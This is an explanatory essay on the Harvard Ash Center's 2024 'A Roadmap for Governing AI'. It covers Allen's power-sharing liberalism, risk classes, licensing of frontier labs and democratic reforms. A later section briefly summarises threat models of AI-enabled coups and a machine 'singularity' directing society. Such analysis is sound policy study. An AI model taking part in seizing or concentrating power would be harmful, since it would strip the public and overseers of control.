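# "A Roadmap for Governing AI": the Harvard Ash Center's Power-Sharing Approach to AI Policy

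## Where the ideas came from, 2021 to 2023

*A Roadmap for Governing AI* is a policy paper on how governments should handle artificial intelligence. Six authors published it at Harvard University in January 2024: Danielle Allen, a political philosopher; Sarah Hubbard, a technologist; Woojin Lim, then an undergraduate; Allison Stanger, a professor of international politics and economics at Middlebury College; Shlomit Wagman, a research fellow at Harvard; and Kinney Zalesne, a member of the same research network as Stanger and Wagman. They wrote for public officials who had to decide how to respond to the technology. Their detailed proposals suit the United States, though they hoped other countries could adapt the approach. They wanted AI policy to limit harm, spread power and promote human flourishing, by which they meant people living well as individuals and as communities. A revised version,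 with Omoaholo Omoakhalen as a seventh author, appeared in the journal *AI and Ethics* in January 2025.

The Ash Center for Democratic Governance and Innovation, part of the Harvard Kennedy School, published the paper. Allen directs the center's Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation, which works on democratic reform, from community projects to national policy. The paper grew out of the lab's GETTING-Plurality research network, which Stanger co-directs and which had already sent policy memos to the White House. The authors disclose the network's funders: the Omidyar Network, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, the professional services firm EY, Microsoft and the Ash Center. At the time, Microsoft was also funding OpenAI, one of the companies whose power worried the authors.

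Much of the thinking is older than the rush to regulate AI that followed ChatGPT. It comes from a theory of justice that Allen had been developing for years and from an attack on the AI industry's aims that she co-signed in 2021.

### Power-sharing liberalism

Liberals hold that governments exist to secure people's rights, which philosophers have usually divided into two kinds. Negative liberties protect people from interference with their person, property, conscience, expression and associations. Positive liberties let them govern their own lives and take part in governing their community, for example by voting or running for office. Allen's theory, power-sharing liberalism, is that a free society must protect people's share in governing as firmly as it protects their private rights. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Danielle Allen thinks our democracy needs renovation* (2023), she complained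 that liberal philosophers had treated participation as expendable for more than a century. In their view, a country might be just even if most people had no say in running it, as long as benevolent officials protected everyone's private rights.

Allen (2023), in *Justice by Means of Democracy*, traces this ranking from the early nineteenth-century French writer Benjamin Constant to John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) set the terms for most later work on the subject. Rawls listed the vote alongside freedom of conscience and said that he ranked neither above the other. But he allowed that a society's difficult historical circumstances might justify curtailing political liberty, though never freedom of conscience. Allen thinks this concession shows which liberty he put first, because the things a philosopher will not trade under pressure are the ones he takes justice to be about.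 She does not rule out trade-offs, but she wants people to exhaust every way of keeping both kinds of liberty first, and then to judge the particular case without assuming that private rights should prevail.

Allen argues that political liberties, such as the vote, matter as much as private ones, such as freedom of conscience. She starts from autonomy. People do well when they can direct their own lives, but laws, customs and the rules of organizations constrain everyone, so a person can be fully autonomous only by helping to make those constraints. Rawls recognized this for churches and clubs, whose members want control over their own rules, and Allen thinks he should have extended the point to the state. Rawls thought this unnecessary because a good constitution would leave private life alone. Allen replies that a state looks neutral only to people who share the culture of those in charge,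 and she cites the disputes over vaccine mandates, abortion and the veil in France. The two kinds of liberty also support each other. Freedom of association is a private right, but it also allows an opposition to organize, which is a large part of why the Chinese government restricts it.

Her other main idea, taken from the philosopher Philip Pettit, is domination, which means being subject to another's power without an effective say over how it is used. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Nora spends her days much as she pleases, but only because her husband lets her, so she is under his control even though he rarely interferes. Allen accepts law and hierarchy if they are legitimate and the people under them share in controlling them. She also accepts social difference, which free association and free contract always produce, but she asks governments to check whether differences between groups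 are giving some of them control over others, and to rewrite the rules where they are. Segregationists in the American South, for example, defended their system as freedom of association, but it gave white people power over Black people in politics, work and social life.

This is why Allen does not think material welfare can make up for lost political agency. According to Allen, late twentieth-century policymakers aimed for growth, taxed some of the proceeds to help the poor, and gave little thought to who held power. A population living comfortably on payments that its rulers could stop would be in Nora's position, however large the payments were. Allen still cares about economic policy, but she judges it by whether it leaves people able to act as political equals.

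Rawls himself made the obvious reply, that few people will ever spend much time on politics and that life holds many other goods. Allen answers that political participation is part of autonomy, and so not just a hobby that some people choose. Her argument seems stronger for the opportunity to participate than for participation itself. Someone who never goes to public meetings still loses something if barred from them, but it is harder to show that this person would flourish more by attending.

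Allen put the political side of the theory more bluntly in an essay for The New Republic, *For True Freedom, We Need Power-Sharing Liberalism*. She borrows the "iron law of oligarchy" from the sociologist Robert Michels, who thought that every organization drifts towards control by a small elite. She calls this capture. She cites a finding by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page that the poorer 90% of the US electorate got the policies they preferred only when the richest 10% wanted the same ones. Party primaries are another route to capture. In 2018 Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, won his party's nomination with the votes of about 3% of his district's electorate, and in 2012 the New York Democrat Grace Meng won hers with about 5%. Neither seat was competitive in the general election, so those few voters in effect chose the member of Congress. Allen counts the technology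 elite, by now gathered around AI, among the groups responsible for capture. They run hugely profitable firms with very few employees, and they are rebuilding the public sphere with little democratic direction. She writes that the worst effect of recent decades' economic policies was ordinary people's loss of agency, not the transfer of wealth to the top one percent.

### "How AI Fails Us"

Allen had made a version of this complaint about AI two years earlier, in *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021). Divya Siddarth and the economist Daron Acemoglu wrote it with Allen, Kate Crawford, James Evans, Michael Jordan and Glen Weyl. Their fields ranged from machine learning to sociology, and several of them held posts at Microsoft. *How AI Fails Us* criticized the goals of the leading AI companies rather than particular techniques such as neural networks. It quoted OpenAI's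 mission statement as the clearest expression of the ambition it opposed: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

The group thought it was a mistake to measure machines against people. A developer who aims to match human performance will tend to build substitutes for workers. The economics of substitution are worst when the machine is about as good as the person, because an employer then has reason to replace the worker, but society gains little when the job gets done about as well as before. The group preferred projects like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which does something people do badly and supplies the results to medical researchers.

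Siddarth and colleagues also object to autonomy because, they argue, intelligence is mostly a property of groups and cultures, not of a single mind as the industry assumes. Early humans with modern anatomy improved their tools very slowly while they lacked institutions for communicating and storing what they had learned. Psychologists have argued that reasoning itself develops through dealings with other people. If that is right, engineers who try to build a fully autonomous machine are leaving out much of what makes people intelligent. They also risk a familiar failure, in which a system optimizes for a measurable target so aggressively that it defeats the target's purpose. The standard example is social media companies that optimized for clicks and ended up promoting outrage.

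The group argues that these two aims concentrate power. A laboratory that wants to show that its machine did the work by itself has good reason to give the machine more computing power and involve fewer people. Money and decisions then collect in what the group calls an engineering elite. The group says that Microsoft, through OpenAI, put $1 billion in a single year into the language model GPT-3, which about 150 staff developed. The group calculates that this was roughly as much capital per employee as the Soviet planning agency, Gosplan, directed in 1975. The comparison proves less than it seems to, since Gosplan's officials were allocating a whole country's capital and OpenAI's staff were spending one company's budget. The analogy is stronger when applied to knowledge. Soviet planners failed because they could not see local conditions, and a few engineers who set goals for everyone else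 may have the same trouble.

The group proposes an alternative, technology that helps people cooperate, and much of its evidence is historical. J. C. R. Licklider, who wanted a partnership between people and computers, funded the network that became the internet. Douglas Engelbart set up a laboratory in 1962 to "augment" human intellect and six years later demonstrated the mouse and on-screen windows. More recent examples are Wikipedia and Taiwan's online platforms for public deliberation, in which the group reports that more than half of the country's 24 million people have taken part. These examples show that people can build useful technology without imitating human beings, but not that cooperative technology as a class does better than autonomous technology. Siddarth and colleagues concede that they have no overall measure of cooperative technology's value.

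The authors' low opinion of what AI was good for dates from 2021. They granted that some of the tools had real uses, but wrote that the dominant approach "consistently fails to deliver on its promise of prosperity", and they pointed to decades of slowing productivity growth. They acknowledge that most of the automation in those decades relied on older robotics, so the figures are weak evidence about modern AI. Since then AI systems have advanced from suggesting lines of code to finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Any doubt that pursuing autonomous systems could produce much of value now looks mistaken. The worry about who controls such systems does not depend on that doubt, and more capable systems make it more pressing.

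Only Allen signed both this paper and the roadmap, though Zalesne commented on a draft in 2021. The roadmap also reuses material from two 2023 papers. Zalesne and Nick Pyati's "Putting Flourishing First" supplied the complaint that technology companies ask whether a product will sell but seldom whether it helps people flourish. "Ethics of Decentralized Social Technologies", which Allen wrote with Lim, Siddarth, Weyl and two others, supplied a list of democratic values for judging technology. The list begins with Allen's difference without domination and ends with collective ownership of the assets a community needs to govern itself.

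### Washington and Brussels in late 2023

"A Roadmap for Governing AI" uses two government measures, both recent at the time, as points of comparison throughout. One was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. It worked mainly through existing agencies. Companies with more than a certain amount of computing power had to report to the Department of Commerce under the Defense Production Act, though the department got no power to license them. The Department of Energy was to develop tools and facilities for testing AI models, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology was to set standards. Biden also created a White House AI Council and a second council, under the director of the Office of Management and Budget, to coordinate the agencies. Allen and colleagues read the order as an extension of two old American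 priorities, national security and economic competitiveness, with added commitments to consumers, workers and small businesses. The dangers it singled out included cyberattacks and AI that makes it easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

Negotiators for the European Union reached political agreement on the AI Act on 8 December 2023. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk:

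- Unacceptable uses, such as social scoring by governments, are illegal.
- High-risk uses are legal if the provider meets set requirements and assesses the system beforehand. They include ranking job applicants, scoring exams, judging creditworthiness and weighing evidence in criminal cases.
- Some other uses carry only a duty to inform people.
- Everything else stays largely unregulated.

The Act's final text was not available when Allen and colleagues wrote, so they took their list of high-risk uses from the European Commission's 2021 proposal. They also say the Act does not regulate the underlying technology. That was a fair description of the proposal, but the December agreement added obligations for companies that make general-purpose models. The paper's larger criticism, that rules of this sort mostly protect negative liberties, still holds. For example, a job applicant gains some protection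 against a biased CV scanner but no new say in how anyone develops such tools.

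## The argument of January 2024: what AI is for, and why concentrated power is a harm

Allen and colleagues thought governments should decide what technology is for before asking which dangers to reduce, the question with which most governments approached AI in 2023. They argue that a government without such a purpose can protect people's existing rights but has little to guide it when a technology rearranges a whole society. They therefore begin with a purpose and work towards policy through four propositions.

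### From flourishing to democracy

The first proposition is that technology ought to advance human flourishing. Hardly anyone would disagree, and "A Roadmap for Governing AI" concedes that it sounds like a company's mission statement. The paper argues that governments should say it anyway, because the pursuit of profit serves flourishing only some of the time. Chemical companies polluted water until regulators made them bear the cost. Other markets are badly designed. AI developers, for example, train models on material scraped from the web, and the people who made it have no continuing claim on the proceeds and no say in how developers use it. The paper treats consumer demand as enough reason to sell a product with minimal risks, but not a dangerous one.

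"A Roadmap for Governing AI" next claims that flourishing requires individual autonomy, including both negative and positive liberties. It argues that people by nature need to direct their own lives and do badly when they cannot. It compares some consumer technology to the bargain autocrats offer, in which people give up freedom for prosperity. A product can be easy and pleasant to use yet leave its users unable to understand what is happening to them or make a real choice about whether to take part.

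The third proposition, that autonomy requires the values of democratic governance, rests on the argument of Allen's book that people need a share in making the rules they live under. The authors name five values that support democratic governance:

- difference without domination
- individual and community self-determination
- egalitarian pluralism
- connective and coordinating capacity
- collective ownership of the assets needed for shared governance

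"A Roadmap for Governing AI" explains the list only briefly, as an attempt to look past elections and checks and balances to the underlying conditions that make autonomy possible. Allen's book clarifies some of the list. The first value is her standard for judging social differences. On connection, she wants institutions to help people form ties both within and outside their own group.

Finally, autonomy requires the material bases of empowerment. *Justice by Association*, Inazu's (2023) review of Allen's book, observes that it is hard to talk seriously about equality with people who do not have enough to eat. Allen's list of necessities, according to the Harvard Gazette, includes affordable health care, low housing and energy costs, good jobs, and a balance between work, private life and civic life. "A Roadmap for Governing AI" places particular emphasis on jobs. It argues that a place in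 the productive economy gives people both prosperity and power, while other arrangements make them trade power for prosperity. Like "How AI Fails Us", it therefore favors technology that expands what workers can do over technology that replaces them. It also calls for workers and owners of capital to share more power.

It is unclear how much further power-sharing should go. If people must help make the rules that constrain them, employees seem to need a share in running the firms where they spend most of their waking hours. A reviewer for the magazine Commonweal was disappointed that Allen's book does not go that far. Allen wants firms to give workers the security and free time to act as citizens, while owners keep much of the control over production. The reviewer, drawing on W. E. B. Du Bois, replies that work is where most people could learn to govern themselves. Without that training,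 it is hard to see how citizens would gain the skills to win the reforms meant to give them time for politics.

"A Roadmap for Governing AI" calls the last three propositions corollaries of the first, but each adds a premise. Someone could agree that technology should help people flourish but think they do so mainly through family, faith or comfort. That person would have no reason yet to worry about who controls AI companies.

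### Bail decisions and three classes of harm

The propositions widen what counts as a risk. Capabilities risk comes from what an AI system itself does, and interaction risk arises when the system interacts with other social or biological systems. Allen and colleagues illustrate both with software that helps courts decide on bail. If the software was trained on data that reflect racial bias, its predictions will reinforce that bias, which is a capabilities risk. The interaction risk is that judges may come to rely on the software and hand over more and more of their own judgment. The public may then stop seeing the courts as legitimate, and the courts may grow weaker.

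Repairing the software would solve only the first problem. A perfectly unbiased program might make the second one worse, since judges would have better reason to defer to it. Testers can look for skewed predictions before anyone uses the program, but they cannot observe in advance what ten years of use will do to a court. "A Roadmap for Governing AI" accepts that the remedy may lie outside the technology. It calls for regulators to work with specialists in each field to decide whether to restrict an AI system or do something else. In the bail case, a legislature might require judges to write out their own reasons.

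"A Roadmap for Governing AI" traces the neglect of such effects to the sources of current regulation. The drafters of frameworks like the EU's AI Act relied heavily on rules for medical and behavioral research, which historically focused on the individual subject. That focus can miss wider effects, as coal shows. Mining harmed individual miners, but an inspector who looked only at them would have missed two larger effects. Coal powered growth that made billions of people more secure, and burning it heated the climate for everybody.

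Allen and colleagues sort interaction risks into three classes, which match the parts of flourishing that they want governments to protect:

- **Individual and community flourishing.** The risks include rapid economic upheaval, declining trust, unequal access to AI tools, and the environmental costs of mining and energy use.
- **Democratic and political stability.** Here the authors list online content that nobody can verify, fraud, overreliance on opaque tools for making policy, companies that shop around for convenient jurisdictions, and conflict between great powers over chips.
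- **Economic empowerment.** This covers job losses in creative work, unclear copyright, poor conditions for miners and data labelers, and exploitative mining and data-scraping abroad.

The classes overlap. Automation threatens incomes, but "A Roadmap for Governing AI" also lists it under political stability because it can undermine political equality. Judges' deference to software belongs mainly in the second class.

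According to Allen and colleagues, Executive Order 14110 began to address the first and third classes but overlooked the second. That is too sweeping, since Biden's order directed the Department of Commerce to look for ways to label synthetic content and trace its origin, included provisions on AI in criminal justice, and encouraged agencies to promote competition in AI. It would be fairer to say that the order treated these as separate problems and did not address whether the public was losing control over the technology as a whole.

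### Concentrated power

The second class also includes the widening gap in power between the public and technology executives and investors. "A Roadmap for Governing AI" later ranks this gap among the most significant challenges. It argues that privately funded development places immense "market, platform, and political power" in the hands of people who seek profit. The paper does not define the three kinds of power, but a company can exercise them by setting prices, cutting off a business that depends on its service, and lobbying the officials who write its rules.

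On Allen's account of domination, concentrated power over AI harms the public even when the executives who hold it behave well and their products are safe. The public has already lost something, as Nora has in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whereas a conventional risk assessment would find no harm until the executives misused their position. The same reasoning applies to officials. "A Roadmap for Governing AI" says that moving authority from companies to federal agencies will succeed only if a self-governing public steers those agencies. But it offers no way to measure the gap in power, so it is hard to tell when a company's influence has become domination.

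Allen gave a fuller account that same month in *The Real Dangers of Generative AI*, an essay written with Glen Weyl, another signatory of "How AI Fails Us". The essay describes two opposite dangers to democracy, which Allen and Weyl (2024) call collapse and singularity.

Collapse means that the basic processes of democracy stop working and chaos follows. Officials need to know who is a citizen, voters need to understand their choices, and opponents of the government need to organize in private. Allen and Weyl expect generative models to make all of this harder. As voices, faces and documents become easier to forge, authorities will rely more on secrets to verify identity, but models are also getting better at inferring secrets from public information. Any fraudster may soon be able to use one to work out where someone went to primary school, as Sherlock Holmes could. Personalized content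 could also leave citizens with few facts in common. In Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*, the lower classes get digital entertainment that distracts them and makes it impossible for them to act together, while the ruling elite all read the same printed newspaper.

Allen and Weyl use "singularity" in a political sense, to mean a single will that directs social life, whereas futurists use it for the point at which technology outruns human control. The single will might belong to a class of engineers, a corporate oligarchy, an authoritarian state or a self-aware machine. To show that power was already concentrating, they compare OpenAI with the Manhattan Project. They say the two had similar budgets after inflation, but the wartime project had more than a thousand times as many employees. Headcount is a poor guide to who makes the decisions, since most people on the Manhattan Project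 had no say in it and did not know what they were building. The difference in scope matters more. The project had one limited aim, and the government ended it, whereas OpenAI wants its systems in most parts of the economy for the long term. Allen and Weyl add that even a dictator has to work through layers of bureaucracy, while a few engineers can change a model's behavior with very little between them and the public.

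The obvious remedy for either danger makes the other worse. A government that restricts AI to prevent chaos may leave it with a few unaccountable companies, and one that slows development may give autocracies the lead. Releasing powerful models freely spreads power, but also the tools of deception. Autocrats have an easier job because concentrated power suits them, so they only have to worry about chaos. Allen and Weyl want democracies to use AI and modern cryptography to strengthen their own institutions, from proof of identity to public debate. They admit that the tools are immature. Platforms for finding agreement among citizens, for instance, mostly rely on everyone taking part in good faith, which is unlikely to continue once the results matter.

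In a later interview with Selcuk Gultasli, *Prof. Allen: AI Should Strengthen Human Judgment, Not Replace It*, Allen said that concentrated private power, which she had earlier described as a future danger, had already arrived, and that Europe had regulated it better than the United States had. She pointed to Elon Musk, who by her estimate controls at least half of the world's satellites and can intervene directly in disputes between states. She cited the East India Company as a precedent, since Britain allowed it to grow and then struggled to control it. She thinks nation-states can win this time too, because people still live in particular places and care about their communities, but she expects a hard fight.

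Others have written on the subject since the roadmap appeared. *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025), like Allen, warns that democracy could be lost gradually, as AI adds to existing concentrations of wealth and power until only a façade remains. In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) stress that computing has always supported the communication that democracies need while also giving rulers instruments of control. "AI-Enabled Coups", which the research organization Forethought published in April 2025, is about a more sudden danger. A small group might seize a state outright if AI could do the work of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation coups have always needed. Breaking up monopolies would do little to stop a head of government who tried this, and the roadmap barely considers this kind of concentration.

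A bigger departure came in February 2026, when *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argued that some AI systems are now centers of power themselves, a fourth actor in society alongside people, the state and enterprises. The claim is that these systems shape information and settle consequential matters with little human involvement, not that they are conscious. "A Roadmap for Governing AI" asks who controls the technology, while *The Digital Gorilla* also calls for checks and balances that treat the technology as a participant. Some of its examples fit the roadmap's view better. A bank that uses AI to approve loans chose the system and can drop it, and calling the system an actor could make it easier for the bank to avoid blame. The idea is more convincing where people can no longer easily go back to making the decisions themselves, as in a court whose judges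 have lost the habit of deciding on bail.

### Present harms and extreme risks

"A Roadmap for Governing AI" also sought to end a dispute between two camps. In 2023 one camp, which included philosophers, computer scientists and industry executives, warned of AI catastrophes as grave as human extinction. The other, which included many social scientists and ethicists, studied harms already under way, such as prejudiced policing software and invasions of privacy. Policymakers were trying to balance the two concerns. Allen and colleagues call this an organizational problem rather than a fundamental philosophical one. In their view, existing agencies can handle the present harms, and a new agency or task force can watch for dangerous capabilities as they emerge.

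They are right that the two concerns are compatible. *Can Humanity Survive AI* gives the example of Sam Bowman, an AI researcher who signed a public letter about extinction and has also worked on revealing and reducing algorithmic bias. Some of the practical work also overlaps. An auditor with access to a model can check both whether it discriminates and whether it helps people build weapons.

But deciding who should handle a problem does not settle how much to spend on it. The two agencies would compete for the same budget and the same engineers, whom *A Roadmap for Governing AI* says government badly needs. To divide the money between a common, moderate harm and an unlikely, enormous one, a legislature has to estimate the odds. It also has to answer the philosophical questions of how much extra weight to give the worst outcomes and whether people not yet born count as much as the living.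 Some of the critics in *Can Humanity Survive AI* consider work on extinction a waste of time and money, and a new office for it would hardly satisfy them. The roadmap itself takes a side when it describes the catastrophes as "far-out and low likelihood" and says that the people who predict them have taken cues from science fiction.

Some policies also reduce one danger but increase another, as Allen's essay with Weyl shows. Releasing a powerful model freely weakens its developer's control, but it also helps anyone who wants to deceive the public. A government has to decide whether to allow the release, and even a perfect division of work among its agencies would not settle that decision.

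### Objections to the step from autonomy to democracy

Most of the argument about power depends on the third proposition. Without it, a well-run company or a benevolent official could look after people's flourishing on their behalf. Reviewers of Allen's book have questioned this step in several ways.

In a review of Allen's work, Clarissa Rile Hayward (2023) finds Allen's account of flourishing plausible but does not see how to choose between it and rival accounts. Some of Hayward's relatives find politics so draining that taking part would get in the way of developing their abilities. Allen's answer to Rawls, that participation is part of autonomy, does not answer the objection that this kind of autonomy may not be good for everyone. In Allen's defense, Hayward suggests that if politics makes people miserable, the fault may lie with a divisive political system, which Allen wants to reform.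 Even people who ignore politics can object to an AI company that makes large decisions for them and gives them no way to respond.

Liberals who put negative liberties first have a different worry, that a state responsible for everyone's share of power will always have a reason to intervene. John Davenport's (2024) review of Allen, though sympathetic, offers the clearest material for this objection. He says that preventing domination will clearly require governments to limit or burden some negative liberties, and may call for moderate paternalism. His examples include compulsory saving (which Social Security already imposes), requiring workers to own part of the company that employs them, nudging tenants towards home ownership, and mixing populations that have segregated themselves. Davenport accepts such measures and would sometimes go further, with hard limits on market share.

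In the roadmap, Allen and her co-authors reply that they want the public sector to invest in public goods and write laws that steer private firms towards those goods, not to take over markets. Her book also calls for a limit on government. *Justice by Means of the Administrative State*, a review in the Michigan Law Review, explains that she wants to balance "energy", a government's capacity to carry out what the people decide, with "republican safety", the safeguards that protect minorities from arbitrary treatment.

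These limits restrict how a state may act more than how much it may do. A law that requires a founder to share ownership with employees leaves the founder fewer choices, however fair the vote that produced it. Allen would say that nobody has dominated the founder, who had an equal part in making the law. Someone who understands freedom as being left alone will say that the founder is less free. More evidence would not settle that disagreement, though it could show whether a particular law reduces domination enough to justify the choices it takes away.

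Another question is who would do the steering. *Liberalism, Postliberalism, and Localism*, a 2023 review in Front Porch Republic, notes that Allen wants experts to serve the people, but that she turns to academic research, including the literature on management, when she asks who will teach citizens to get along with those unlike them. The review concludes that experts end up as the people's tutors again. The Michigan Law Review piece welcomes a similar role for experts, arguing that regulatory agencies are better placed than legislatures to carry out Allen's principles. The roadmap also gives much of its work to agencies.

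Allen's later remarks make that reliance look risky. She told Gultasli that small, wealthy minorities had captured American institutions through deals with technology companies. She said that debating particular AI rules was therefore "operating at the wrong level" and that working democracy had to come first. If she is right, a strong AI agency created before democratic reforms could serve the companies it was supposed to restrain.

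## The recommendations, from the 2024 preprint to the 2025 journal article

In the January 2024 preprint, Allen and colleagues set out six tasks for governments and tie sixteen key recommendations to them. Existing agencies would do most of the daily work. A new AI Regulatory Body would coordinate them and take charge of the most advanced models. Reforms to elections and civic life would help the public steer the agencies.

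### Harms and low-risk tools

The first task is to prevent and reduce harm. Allen and colleagues start from the EU's list of high-risk uses, which they find impressive but too narrow. It leaves out harm done in building AI systems, such as poor labor conditions and climate damage. It is too lenient on some dangerous uses, including facial recognition linked to human rights abuses, and it has no plan for new dangers as systems grow more powerful. They would keep the EU's four levels of risk. Companies and regulators would write the criteria for each level together, then set matching standards for testing, outside audits and security.

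Agencies that already enforce consumer, labor, health and anti-discrimination law would apply it to AI. Each would need an office with expertise in the technology and its ethics, modeled on the Innovation Lab at the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The AI Regulatory Body would help the agencies agree on definitions, so that "high risk" meant the same thing to a bank regulator as to a hospital regulator. Legislators could also offer tax breaks or research money to developers who cover the costs their products impose on others and let the public help design them.

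Low-risk tools would get much lighter treatment. The National Institute of Standards and Technology might set up an independent certification board with industry support, modeled on what the preprint calls the Vitamin Board. A developer would declare that its app posed minimal risk and apply for a certificate, hoping the certificate would help sales. The AI Regulatory Body would routinely audit the board's catalog.

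This would spare officials from examining thousands of apps, including the many that developers build on freely available models. But developers would choose their own category, and the preprint proposes no penalty for choosing the wrong one. An audit of the catalog would also miss any developer who never applied for a certificate.

### Licensed labs and public computing

The second task is to notice new capabilities as they emerge and keep them under human control. Allen and colleagues want the AI Regulatory Body to license labs whose research is expected to produce models with new capabilities. To keep its license, a lab would have to meet standards for security and for testing a model from training to deployment. The Body would also set "gating criteria", the conditions a model with new capabilities must meet before release. The preprint does not suggest any criteria, though they would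 determine how strict the system was.

The Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security would run their own tests, including red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack or misuse a system to find out what it can do. Testing would take a great deal of computing power, so the preprint recommends that the Department of Energy invest in public computing that is independent of the private sector. The reasons given for choosing that department are its experience with the national laboratories and its ties to the national security agencies. Public computing also serves the paper's larger aim, because an agency that relies on a company's machines and test results would find it hard to contradict the company.

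Allen still supported licensing in *AI can make governing better instead of worse*, a Harvard Kennedy School interview from about early 2025. She wanted the federal government to license leading AI firms as it does high-risk national laboratories, and to require them to report their discoveries as they go. Her reason was that nobody knows what will become possible once human intelligence can be copied at scale. The comparison is loose, since the government owns most of the national laboratories and funds them, and a license would give it much less control over a private firm.

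### Bad actors, public goods and public servants

The third task is to stop people from using AI to do harm. Allen and colleagues worry about faked declarations by world leaders that might start a conflict, impersonators who get into bank accounts, and AI-designed schemes that launder money through gaps between countries' financial systems. They make four recommendations:

- Make AI systems more transparent and easier to audit, so that investigators can see how people misuse them.
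- Cooperate across borders on security incidents, shared information and ethical guidelines.
- Invest in red teaming and other security measures that stop attackers from extracting sensitive information from models.
- Redesign the digital ecosystem to limit synthetic content, with tools that prove what is authentic and detect what is not.

These are vaguer than the licensing proposals, and none names a body to carry it out. The last is especially ambitious, since anyone running a downloaded model on their own computer can turn off its watermarking.

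The fourth task is to steer the technology towards public goods. Its three recommendations are to give opportunities as much attention as harms, to look for opportunities in every area where the paper looks for risks, and to fund research and development publicly. The opportunities include personalized teaching, drug development, and tools that protect people from fraud by putting what they read in context. The argument for public funding is strongest where a tool would help everyone but no company could make enough money from it. The preprint does not say how much public money to spend or which agency should spend it.

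The fifth task is staffing this work. "A Roadmap for Governing AI" recommends that colleges with many science and engineering graduates build an expectation that those graduates will spend part of their careers in national service. An expectation is a weak tool when AI companies are competing for the same people. The paper also recommends that AI teams in government always include people trained in ethics, whom Biden's order mentioned in its principles but left out of its section on hiring.

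### Elections and public deliberation

The sixth task is to strengthen democratic steering capacity, the public's ability to direct how technology develops. Allen and colleagues recommend non-partisan primaries with either ranked-choice or approval voting. In ranked-choice voting, voters rank the candidates. If nobody has a majority, officials eliminate the last-placed candidate, transfer those votes to each voter's next choice, and repeat until someone wins. In approval voting, voters mark every candidate they find acceptable, and the candidate with the most marks wins.

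The idea is that candidates who need support from their rivals' voters have a reason not to insult them. That should reduce demand for toxic campaign material, which generative AI makes cheap to produce. Non-partisan primaries would also address Allen's complaint that a few primary voters decide safe seats.

Better ballots may not lead to better AI policy, since a legislator who no longer fears a party primary still hears from AI companies' lobbyists. The preprint recommends adopting these reforms, but its discussion is more tentative and calls for political scientists to keep studying them. It mentions undisclosed campaign money and voter suppression but makes no recommendation on either. Allen later told Gultasli that money in politics and the erosion of voting rights were the two main things the United States had to fix.

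The other recommendation is that governments and philanthropists fund digital tools that improve representation. The preprint's examples include Polis, software that lets people describe their views in their own words and then searches for unexpected agreement. Allen told Harvard Kennedy School that Polis requires participants to respond to other people's comments before posting their own. According to the Ash Center, California has since passed a law intended to make its state-run deliberation program last. But such tools give the public power over AI only if officials have to act on the results or at least respond to them, a requirement the preprint does not include.

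### A frontier model and a hiring tool

An imaginary case shows how the parts would work together in the United States. A frontier lab plans a model with new capabilities, and a start-up later uses it to build software that ranks job applicants.

1. The AI Regulatory Body licenses the lab to do the research.
2. During training, the lab tests the model against the Body's standards, and independent auditors check the tests.
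3. The Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security use public computers to look for dangerous capabilities.
4. The AI Regulatory Body applies its gating criteria and decides whether the lab can release the model. If the lab wants to let anyone download it, regulators have to approve that too.
5. The start-up builds its tool. The EU's list counts recruitment software as high-risk, so the start-up cannot use the industry certification board. It has to test the tool and have an independent auditor check the results.
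6. Employers start using the tool. The agency responsible for employment discrimination handles complaints, and rejected applicants can sue. The preprint does not name the agency, but it would presumably be the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.
7. The AI Regulatory Body works with labor specialists to look for wider effects. If most large employers bought the same tool, for example, someone it scored badly might struggle to find work anywhere.

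If the start-up made a tool that only scheduled interviews, it could declare minimal risk and go to the certification board.

The system would give the applicant much better protection against bias, but it does not settle whether the lab or the start-up is responsible when a flaw in the model makes the tool discriminate. It also gives applicants little more say than the AI Act does, because legislators would only reward public involvement in design, not require it.

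The protections also depend on legislatures that companies can lobby. Colorado's AI Act, the first comprehensive state AI law, lost its ban on algorithmic discrimination and its requirement for impact assessments. Tech Policy Press's *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* reports that more than 150 industry lobbyists apparently worked to weaken the law.

### A global accord and changes inside companies

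Allen and colleagues think familiar agencies can manage most domestic regulation, but international rules and the governance of AI companies will be harder. They propose a global accord in which countries would promise not to be the first to use generative foundation models, the large models behind systems like ChatGPT, against civilians or digital infrastructure, and not to allow unregulated open-source releases.

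The preprint suggests two models for an international body. One is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. An AI version would respect each country's control over AI within its borders, provided the country pledged not to be the first to use AI weapons against another country's civilians and critical infrastructure. The other is the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental organization that publishes standards on money laundering, has its members review one another and lists the countries that fall short.

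The second approach looks easier to imitate. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium, but an AI model is harder to track because a government can copy it onto a drive, and the victim of a cyberattack may never learn who launched it. A country could therefore break a no-first-use pledge without anyone being able to prove it. The task force's methods would suit the rule on open release better, since inspectors could at least check whether a country had a licensing law and enforced it.

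Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* lists UN Secretary-General António Guterres and three founders of OpenAI, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, among those who also called for an AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. But Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* says that international agreements are years away and that Congress should act first. That is a problem for the roadmap, which holds that domestic rules need a global framework to be stable.

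Allen and colleagues want experiments in how AI companies are governed. They wrote soon after OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, reinstated him within days and lost most of its members. They concluded that a lab will struggle to serve both a nonprofit mission and investors who want profits. Their suggestions include strict limits on investment, tough intellectual property rules, and using the conditions nonprofits must meet to stay tax-exempt. Labs might also put representative members of the public on their boards or regularly consult citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people study and deliberate on a question.

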